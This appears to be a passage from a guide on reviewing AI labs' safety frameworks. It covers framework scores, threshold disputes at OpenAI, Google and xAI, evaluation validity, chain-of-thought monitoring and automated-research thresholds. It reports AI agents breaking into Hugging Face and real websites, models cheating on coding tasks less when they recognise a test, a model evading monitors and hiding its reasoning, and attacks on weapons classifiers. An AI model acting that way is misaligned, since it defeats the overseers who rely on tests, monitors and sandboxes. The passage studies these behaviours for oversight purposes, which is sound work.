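Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentioned the subject, 50% for a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100% for the highest possible standard. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it. Firm wording earned more than discretionary wording, so the scores partly reflect whether outsiders could check a promise. Overall, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and Google DeepMind 20%. Google DeepMind scored slightly below Meta, partly because of phrases such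 as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which also covers research and model reports, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta.

The scores measure whether and how fully a company has written something down. A company that set a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model could still score well for having a threshold. They also don't measure what a company did afterwards. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

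Anyone citing these scores should also check the dates and versions. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and the company has since rewritten that policy. The score a company could reach by copying its peers' best practices was 51% in an earlier version of the paper and is now 54%, but the main results table still shows 51%.

Wang and colleagues studied the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on them, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13%.

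The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The researchers looked for evidence that a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, ran a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. The average score was 17%, or about 8 yes answers out of 48, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. Wang and colleagues also think the commitment on weights was a poor fit for some signatories, which largely don't develop models. In a tracing table, a zero belongs under "not shown", because it doesn't mean the company broke its promise.

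A "yes" can be just as hard to interpret. One question was whether the company advances AI safety research, and a "yes" could mean that it does so a little or a great deal.

Total scores are a poor guide to consistency. If Calder satisfied 27 of the 30 questions, its 90% would beat every real company in the study. But the three it missed could be the ones on model weights, and Calder's strategy fails if someone steals its weights. The reviewer should therefore use such a study for the individual scores and the evidence behind them. The six questions also fit the researchers' advice to governments, which is that a commitment should state its goal and what evidence would be enough, and should let the public verify the result, for example through a report six months later.

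### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. One of the requirements for this level in OpenAI's framework is "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These would protect against, for instance, a model that deceives staff or sabotages research.

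The next column of the same table describes the risks that the safeguards address. The first is that AI could automate cyberattacks and increase their number. The second begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and concerns models that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring. Long-range autonomy means that a model can carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack, without a person directing it.

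The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, read the requirement literally. It argued that OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards because the model was High in cybersecurity, and it saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's further argument that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public tests of autonomous work. The group also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

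OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had always intended the safeguards to apply only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

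The text gives each side some support. The requirement contains no condition about autonomy, which favours The Midas Project, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. But the only risk in that row that involves a model escaping control is the one that depends on autonomy, so it would make some sense for the safeguard to depend on it too. Before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the April 2025 version by AI Lab Watch, a critic of OpenAI, had suggested in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and added that this was "not clear". This makes it more believable that the wording was ambiguous, but it also means that OpenAI could have found and fixed the ambiguity long before the launch.

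The two readings differ most in what OpenAI has to prove. OpenAI's framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that could show a model is safe despite possible misalignment. On The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could therefore have cited the model's limited autonomy, but it would have had to gather the evidence and defend it in a safeguards report. On OpenAI's reading, a model without long-range autonomy never triggers the requirement, so OpenAI doesn't need to write the report.

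That difference matters because OpenAI had no robust evaluation for long-range autonomy. It acknowledged this in the system card and said it had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands. It also reported that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

OpenAI took the opposite approach to uncertainty about cyber skills, treating the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence because it could not rule this out. If it had applied the same rule to autonomy, it might well have needed the safeguards on either reading. OpenAI's best defence is that its tests and experts gave it some positive reason to think the model lacked this autonomy.

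A fair entry in the tracing table would be: "The trigger is unclear. On the broad reading, OpenAI did not show that it met the requirement. On the narrow reading, the requirement did not apply if OpenAI was right about the model's autonomy, but OpenAI could not test that autonomy robustly." OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but conceded that this monitoring checked activity too late to prevent harm and would not have been adequate for a safeguards report.

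The wording also matters legally because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that fines can reach $1 million per violation, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The state's Attorney General would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation.

The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) reports that the models had apparently worked without human direction for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

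By then critics were also arguing over a second clause, under which a model can count as Critical in cybersecurity if it can produce working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston thought the July models met this standard on a plain reading, but he conceded that OpenAI might dispute whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified stronger safeguards, so the clause's unclear wording could determine whether work on a model stops.

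### Triggers at Google and xAI

Unclear triggers have caused problems at other companies too. Gallagher's article on The Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a case at Google. Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a public reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

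Google told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had run further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. Outsiders could not tell from the commitment whether a jump of 53 points on one test was "material". A numerical threshold would have helped, as would a promise to publish a short explanation whenever Google decides that an update does not need new evaluations.

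A commitment with a numerical limit can still be hard to check if it is unclear which models it covers. xAI set a 50% limit on dishonest answers in the MASK test. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but its critics disagreed.

### Two goals that Anthropic graded

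On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported results for two goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One was to build an in-house method of attacking its weapons filters, and for the method's combined findings to be more substantial than those of its outside bug hunters. The other was a pair of ambitious security research projects.

Anthropic could check its red-teaming goal because the goal included a comparison. Between 20 April and 11 September, Anthropic paid outsiders for ways around its biological weapons classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. It then gave its automated system the same eight questions and tested each against three generations of classifier, for 24 pairs in total. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests ran for weeks or months.

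The 24 results are related, because a system that does well on a question against one classifier will probably do well on it against the next. But even if they count as only eight independent contests, a system that was only as good as the best human would win all eight about once in 256 attempts. If the scoring was fair, this is strong evidence that Anthropic met its goal.

Outsiders can't yet judge the scoring because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has not explained how it decided which attack was better, though it plans to publish a longer account. The figures also cover only biological weapons, so they don't show how the system performs against filters for chemical ones. The reviewer could write "met, on the lab's own evidence" and revisit the entry when the longer account appears.

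The security research is harder to grade. The first project was to prototype Anthropic's main workflows under extreme security. Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this project, although it had set physical security aside in favour of other work.

Whether this counts as success depends on whether physical security was one of the substantive components. If the purpose was to learn how much isolated computers would slow staff down, Anthropic could learn most of that without building stronger walls, but it left out a large part of the answer if the purpose was to learn what a fully secure research site would require. Anthropic set no test that would settle which purpose applied, so "partly met, no stated test" is the fairest entry. Disclosing the omission was still valuable because readers would otherwise have had no reason to ask about it.

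In a single sentence, Anthropic described the second project, the prototype for checking which weights produced an output, as both "broadly achieved" and achieved "in full". More concretely, it reported that while building the prototype it began attaching digital signatures to all the model output that passes through its internal systems, and that these have already caught one rare and harmless error.

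Research goals are harder to define than contests because nobody knows at the start what the work will show. But a lab can still decide in advance what it will try and what it will report. For the first project, Anthropic could have promised to run three named workflows in the secure environment for two weeks, then publish how much slower they were and which controls were missing. It would have met this goal whether the slowdown was 5% or 50%.

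The same approach would improve one of the Roadmap's current goals, to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic has good reasons to keep the details private, but it could say that the list has, for example, 40 items and that it will finish at least 32. It added goals on the physical security of data centres and on platform security in October, so it would also have to say what happens when the list changes. If a lab adds easy items, the share it has completed can rise while the hard ones remain undone.

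### Precision and flexibility

Labs have a serious argument against making their commitments this precise, which is that such rules go out of date quickly. Since 2025, for example, OpenAI has removed hacking puzzles that had become trivial from its cyber evaluations, stopped reporting results for school-level and college-level puzzles, and repeatedly added harder simulated networks. If its framework had fixed a pass mark on the original puzzles, the rule would soon have been useless. Gallagher cites a similar argument by the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed technical standards is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones.

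Precise rules can also give a lab a motive to avoid admitting that it has crossed a threshold. If a test result would force a company to stop work while its rivals continue, everyone involved has a reason to hope for a different result. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the old version of Anthropic's policy. He does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

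But a lab can be precise about its procedure and its evidence while leaving the technical details open. For example, OpenAI had set pass marks on three cyber evaluations, and in February, after GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, it treated the model as High in cyber capability without waiting for proof that it was. OpenAI could write this into its framework as a general rule: "We will set pass marks before testing, publish the results, and treat a model as High unless we can explain why it is not." It could then replace the evaluations every few months without changing the rule.

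OpenAI's framework already contains one commitment of this kind. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if it announces the change, keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, shares information to support that claim, and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The last condition is hard to check, but anyone can see whether OpenAI made the announcement. OpenAI can make this commitment without predicting which safeguards will matter in three years.

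A procedural rule weakens a lab's motive to deny that a threshold has been crossed, because the lab no longer benefits from uncertainty. Some motive remains, since the lab still chooses the evaluations and the pass marks, but its strength in practice is uncertain. OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, even though this required stronger safeguards. Constantin put the computing overhead of one of these, OpenAI's new monitoring, at about 20%. So a lab will sometimes declare a threshold crossed despite the added burden. But OpenAI did so weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when a denial would have been hard to defend, and it may be less willing when the evidence is private.

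Procedures also can't entirely replace firm limits on what a lab will do. Gallagher argues that audits achieve little if companies write standards that are easy to pass. Similarly, a lab that promises only to hold meetings and publish reports could keep those promises and still release a model that is too dangerous under its own strategy. A good plan therefore needs at least a few firm limits, such as OpenAI's position on internet access during training, alongside procedures for questions that nobody can settle yet.

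When a precise rule goes out of date, the lab can amend it. Calvin complained about GPT-5.3-Codex partly because OpenAI neither admitted to missing its own requirement nor updated that requirement before the release. If OpenAI had published its narrower wording in January, critics could still have called the new rule too weak, but everyone would have known which rule applied on launch day.

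## Testing whether evaluations measure what the strategy relies on

A test listed in the tracing table can reveal very little about the assumption beside it. Calder's strategy relies on noticing when its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If Calder's only test were a school biology exam, the model's mark, high or low, wouldn't show whether it could give that help. The reviewer therefore has to look at what each evaluation involves.

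### From an assumption to a decision

For each key assumption, the reviewer takes four steps:

1. Find the evaluation that the lab cites in support of the assumption.
2. Compare what the test measures with what the assumption claims.
3. Look for a stated result that would change a decision, such as whether to release a model.
4. Find out who makes that decision, and whether they can set the result aside.

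Calder cites its novice trials. Suppose it recruits 40 people with no training in biology, lets 20 of them use the model, and gives everyone a week to plan how to make a known weapon. Experts judge that five of the 20 people with the model produced a workable plan, compared with two of the 20 without it.

The assumption is about making a weapon, but the trial measures planning. Someone with a workable plan might still fail in the laboratory, so the trial could overstate the danger. It could also understate the danger, because an attacker with six months might get far more help from the model than a volunteer with a week. The trial is also small. If the model gave no help, a gap this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in five.

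Calder has promised not to release a model above its threshold without the filter, but has never said how large a gap would put a model above that threshold. A manager who wants to release on time can therefore call five against two a fluke, even if a worried colleague considers it a warning. The reviewer would write "no stated result" beside this evaluation.

Real plans leave similar room for judgement. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The company's experts draft each risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough. The officer also rules on what the policy means. At OpenAI, leadership decides after hearing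 from the Safety Advisory Group.

### Evaluation reports in 2025 and since

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch applied much the same reasoning to reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' safety claims, largely because the companies did not explain how they drew conclusions from test results.

For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was close to losing its value, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, without saying what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman complained that readers could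 not see how the conclusions followed from the results, though he did not show that any of these models was dangerous.

Labs now explain more about their evaluations. When OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, it published the two conditions that define that level and described the attacks that led to the decision. Anthropic now explains its reasoning about risk in long reports, and for one test it has stated what score would worry it. Researchers also have STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared recent reports with this standard and called for more transparency where reporting was still limited.

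Outsiders have also begun to see some of the private evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside these companies. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

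### Faults to look for

Many tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. A model that breaks into a well-protected computer has that ability, but one that fails may also have it if the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts. Google DeepMind first scored one of its models at about 0.15 on a test of AI research, counting a single attempt at each task. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

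Stein-Perlman found a similar difference between testers. On part of a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, METR had got a score of 0.51 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6, but Anthropic got only 0.21 from the same model and 0.24 from its successor. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why. A low score should reassure a reviewer only if the lab describes how hard it tried to get a high one.

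A test also loses its value when every new model passes it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test's material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on the new version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test could still be used to distinguish between the two models.

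Labs do not always acknowledge that a test can no longer rule out danger once models become too good at it. Anthropic did so when it reported on Claude Sonnet 3.7, saying it no longer considered one of its biology tests valid for this purpose. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic did not repeat this warning when it reported on Claude 4. By August 2026, the company had the same problem with its tests for automated research. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic still rated this risk as low, but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

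A perfect score on a test of good behaviour can be informative if worse models fail the same test. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead, as its agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. If Sol had never tried it either, nobody could have told whether Astra was well behaved or the test was too easy to pass.

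Reviewers should also compare the date of a threshold with the date of the result. If Calder wrote down "a gap of three workable plans" after seeing five against two, it would have known that the result met the threshold when it chose it. A later change doesn't prove bad faith, since a lab may have found a real flaw in the old wording. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons between its first two risk reports. In a commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepted the new wording on research but worried that the new wording on weapons covers only models that replace scarce human experts. Reviewers can apply both versions of a threshold to the same evidence and report whether the answer changes.

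Some models can recognise a test. Anthropic deliberately trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue rewards, then gave it coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. According to Mowshowitz, the model cheated significantly less when the description presented the task as a test for cheating, and it often explained in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour. Before the training, the same description had made little difference.

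Good behaviour in tests is much less reassuring if a model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous fault. A sound model always passes the test, and a faulty one passes 10% of the time, so a pass cuts the probability of a fault to about 9%. But if a faulty model recognises the test and therefore passes 90% of the time, a pass only cuts the probability to about 47%. The reviewer should look for evidence that the lab ran the same test with and without signs that it was a test, or compared the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

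Unplanned events are useful evidence here because nobody designed them for the model to pass. Anthropic's argument about misalignment relies partly on the claim that it would notice serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz objects that the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and broke into real websites in three incidents, before Anthropic noticed. It found out through a large review of past records, prompted by events at OpenAI. No planned test had produced this evidence against Anthropic's claim, though it doesn't show that the company would miss a more dangerous incident.

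Finally, some judgements rest on staff opinion. Anthropic's estimate that AI speeds up robotics research by 10% came from one interview. Staff may know more than any test can capture, especially about work that has no benchmark. But they have a stake in the answer, and when they judge their own productivity, they can't easily tell how they would have done without AI. A lab can strengthen this evidence by publishing how many people it asked, what it asked them, and how much they disagreed.

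### OpenAI and readable reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second AI system can read it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that this can be far more effective than watching only what a model does. In August 2026, when OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it announced that monitors would read Astra's chain of thought during training and evaluation and alert its security staff to high-risk activity.

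The key assumption is that a model's written reasoning will reveal misbehaviour, even if the model has a motive to hide it. Researchers call this property monitorability and have long thought that it might not last. In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere described it in a paper as a new and fragile opportunity (TNW, 2026).

OpenAI tests both monitorability itself and a related ability, how well a model can control its own chain of thought when told to. In an earlier study, OpenAI judged that this second ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. The company acknowledged that it was using a practical substitute, because it is hard to reproduce all the motives a model might have for avoiding a monitor. The tests therefore don't quite test the assumption, since they measure what a model can hide on request but not how often it would choose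 to hide anything.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reported that the model's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over its reasoning, was less likely to write down incriminating information, and sometimes succeeded in avoiding detection when testers instructed it to. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease "substantial".

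OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing Astra anyway. The worst results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors, and in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also called alignment its "primary lever" against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. Gizmodo reports that Astra's better compliance with cybersecurity restrictions made OpenAI confident enough to release it.

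A reviewer should check whether the evidence of better alignment depends on readable reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, the drop could mean that Astra behaved better, that its misbehaviour was harder to see, or both. The hacking test in which Sol misbehaved 56% of the time is stronger evidence because it measured actions, by counting attempts to reach forbidden targets.

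Because Astra reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development as well as before release, and the company specified that they must quickly detect and contain harmful unauthorised actions. It extended monitoring to all public use of the model with tools. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the monitors examine the agent's actions and the wider context as well as its reasoning, and can pause or end a task. Examining actions is a sensible response to less readable reasoning, since an action leaves a trace even without readable reasoning behind it.

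But the fall in monitorability did not trigger any of these requirements. OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, and Astra reached Critical because of its hacking ability. Neither of the company's two September posts on Astra gives a level of monitorability below which OpenAI would hold a model back. OpenAI promised to keep investigating and wrote that the results showed the importance of finding ways to check alignment without reading the chain of thought.

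The lack of a stated minimum for monitorability matters most for models still in training, when OpenAI depends mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. Better alignment in a finished model may make up for weaker monitoring of that model, but it cannot make up for weaker monitoring of an unfinished successor whose alignment nobody has established. A fair entry would be: "OpenAI tested the assumption and published an unfavourable result. It added monitoring of actions, but has stated no minimum for monitorability."

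Outsiders have asked for something close to that minimum. Fortune (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Kokotajlo worried that other developers might go further than OpenAI in using designs that make reasoning harder to read. Pachocki had written that he thought confused reporting about Astra might start "a race into unmonitorability", which he wanted to prevent.

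### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic considers its models to have reached the threshold for automated research if they could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold reached if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. For this second test, Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress".

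The policy explains the phrase with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples the computing power it uses, and its methods become three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as 9 times the computing power. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, which multiplies the total by 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling 9 to get 18 would set the threshold far too low. Progress at *r* times the normal pace multiplies the total by 9 to the power *r* each year.

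| Pace compared with normal | Gain in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold |
| 1.5 | 27-fold |
| 1.9 | About 65-fold |
| 2 | 81-fold |
| 2.8 | About 470-fold |

These gains follow from the policy's example and are not measurements of Anthropic's progress. The doubled pace must be more than twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

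Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of the real danger, a year in which AI's own research produces a thousandfold to ten-billionfold gain. In the policy's example, a thousandfold gain would take only about 3.1 times the normal pace, even though it sounds far beyond 81-fold. The warning may therefore come later than it seems to.

#### Could the models replace the staff?

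Anthropic's main test here is CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. Model 2, an internal model, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

Naming the 85% threshold in advance answers Stein-Perlman's main complaint. But the test covers only part of a researcher's job, because somebody has already chosen each problem and shown that it has a solution. A model could score above 85% and still be poor at deciding what to study, but a score well below 85% is fairly good evidence that the models can't yet replace the staff, provided Anthropic gave them a fair chance to succeed. Anthropic also left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This keeps the test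 hard but lowers that model's score, so the improvement since then may look larger than it was.

#### Has progress doubled?

The published estimates of the acceleration are close to a factor of 2 but uncertain. In its August risk report, Anthropic put it at less than 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. These estimates cover different sets of models, so a reviewer shouldn't read them as a trend.

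METR made the most thorough estimate, after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Because that interval includes 2, the scores alone are not enough to determine whether the rate of progress has doubled. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

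METR measured acceleration against the period before October 2025, while the policy requires a baseline without significant help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research before then, METR's baseline is too fast and the true acceleration is greater than 1.9. But the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress, which would lower the figure if that progress was faster than METR's average.

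#### Is AI the cause?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is mostly relevant to this part of the definition. It grades the company's AI research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. No area had reached AL5.

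The 26% measures how much work people hand over, not how fast the work goes. If AI did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would finish its work about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or lower, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Anthropic also used AI to judge the work, so the grades may be skewed by any blind spots the judge shares with the models being assessed.

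METR's faster trend also starts too early for AI-led research to explain how it began. The trend starts in October 2025, and four months later AI was still leading less than 1% of the research. AI in a supporting role might explain the start. METR found that AI's contribution grew over time. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, METR's best guess was that AI now causes about 80% of the speed-up, while a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have helped to start it. The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible, and the evidence supports that more strongly than it supports a doubling.

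Staff estimates point the same way, but the size of the effect is very different. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but overall progress had only about doubled. Anthropic's policy already warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A reviewer who had only the 12-fold estimate would think the threshold had been far exceeded, while one who had only the 26% figure might think it was still some way off.

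Much of the best evidence is private. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it relied on expectations about future models. There is a good argument for this, because benchmark scores describe research that has already happened, and Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But Zinner points out that the company has not said which future models it means, what acceleration it expects, or when. The reviewer could write that the threshold is met by the lab's own forecast, and that public evidence is compatible with a doubling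 but does not establish one.

### When the evidence is weak but the plan is coherent

A plan can be consistent with its strategy even if the supporting evidence is weak. Anthropic's strategy, for example, requires a warning before AI research speeds up dangerously, and its plan contains a threshold meant to give that warning, so the plan follows from the strategy even if the measurements are poor. The reviewer should record that the plan contains an evaluation for the assumption that a warning will come, and separately record how well the evaluation supports it.

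The exception is a plan that can work only if the test result is conclusive. Suppose Calder will switch on its filter only after a trial has proved that the model helps novices. With 20 people in each group, the trial will often miss a real effect, so the filter may stay off when the strategy requires it to be on. Calder's plan then fails the consistency check because it relies on a trial that is too small to detect the effect reliably.

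If Calder instead keeps the filter on until a trial has ruled out substantial help, an unclear result is less convenient for Calder but leaves the protection in place. The reviewer should therefore find out what each lab does when a test is inconclusive. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, and so did Anthropic when it counted an expected doubling as enough. OpenAI has no comparable rule for monitorability, so the reviewer cannot tell what it would do if the next model's reasoning were even harder to read.

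A weak result is also a reason to ask for a better test by a set date. Calder could repeat its trial with 200 people in each group. If the same proportions produced workable plans (50 people with the model and 20 without), chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 10,000 trials.

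## Comparing dates and resources with the lab's own forecasts

A plan can support every claim in a lab's strategy and still come too late. Suppose Calder promises to secure its weights by 31 December, which fills the empty row in its tracing table. If Calder also expects that by 30 September it will have a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, that model's weights would be unsecured for three months.

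The reviewer can find faults like this by comparing the plan's dates with the lab's own forecasts of how fast AI will advance. A mismatch with an outside forecast, even a more accurate one, could just mean that the lab and the outside forecaster disagree about the future.

### Calculating the margin

The calculation is a subtraction:

> Margin = date the lab expects the capability − date the safeguard is due

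A positive margin means the safeguard comes first. If the forecast is a range, the reviewer subtracts the safeguard's due date from both ends. For example, if Calder expects the dangerous model between 1 March and 30 September and its filter is due on 30 June, the margin runs from minus four months to plus three.

Some safeguards have to be ready earlier than others. Calder needs the filter when it gives users the model, but it needs protection against theft as soon as the weights exist, which could be months before release. Monitoring for sabotage by the model has to start during training.

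A range also leaves out how likely each date is. If Calder put the chance of having the model before 30 June at 20%, its filter would have the same chance of being late. That might be tolerable for a minor harm, but it is harder to accept for biological weapons, which Calder's strategy is about.

### Anthropic's monitoring and security goals

In its Roadmap, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027". In an update of 5 May 2026, it refers more loosely to "the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". The table compares both forecasts with the due dates of two Roadmap goals, taking "early 2027" to mean January to March. The last row assumes that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run also delays the capability by six weeks.

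| Forecast | Margin for central monitoring records, due 1 January 2027 | Margin for main security goal, due 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| "Early 2027" | 0 to +3 months | −6 to −3 months |
| "Next 1-2 years" from May 2026 | +4 to +16 months | −2 to +10 months |
| "Early 2027" plus six weeks | +1½ to +4½ months | −4½ to −1½ months |

The monitoring goal is on time in every row, though with no margin in the worst case. The security goal is three to six months late under the first forecast. That delay matters because a model that could automate research would be especially valuable to steal.

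Anthropic expects to have accomplished "most of the goals" by the time its systems reach this level, and its examples include the monitoring records but not the July security goal. Its dates are therefore consistent with that statement. Its models would also have some protection before July, since existing security stays in place and Anthropic will presumably finish many of the listed improvements before the deadline.

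"Plausible, as soon as" also describes the early end of a forecast, not the date by which the lab thinks the capability is as likely as not to have arrived. If Anthropic thought this capability had a 15% chance of arriving before July 2027, the security goal would probably be on time. Anthropic hasn't published a probability, so a reviewer can report that the goal would be late in a case the company considers plausible, but not that the company expects it to be late.

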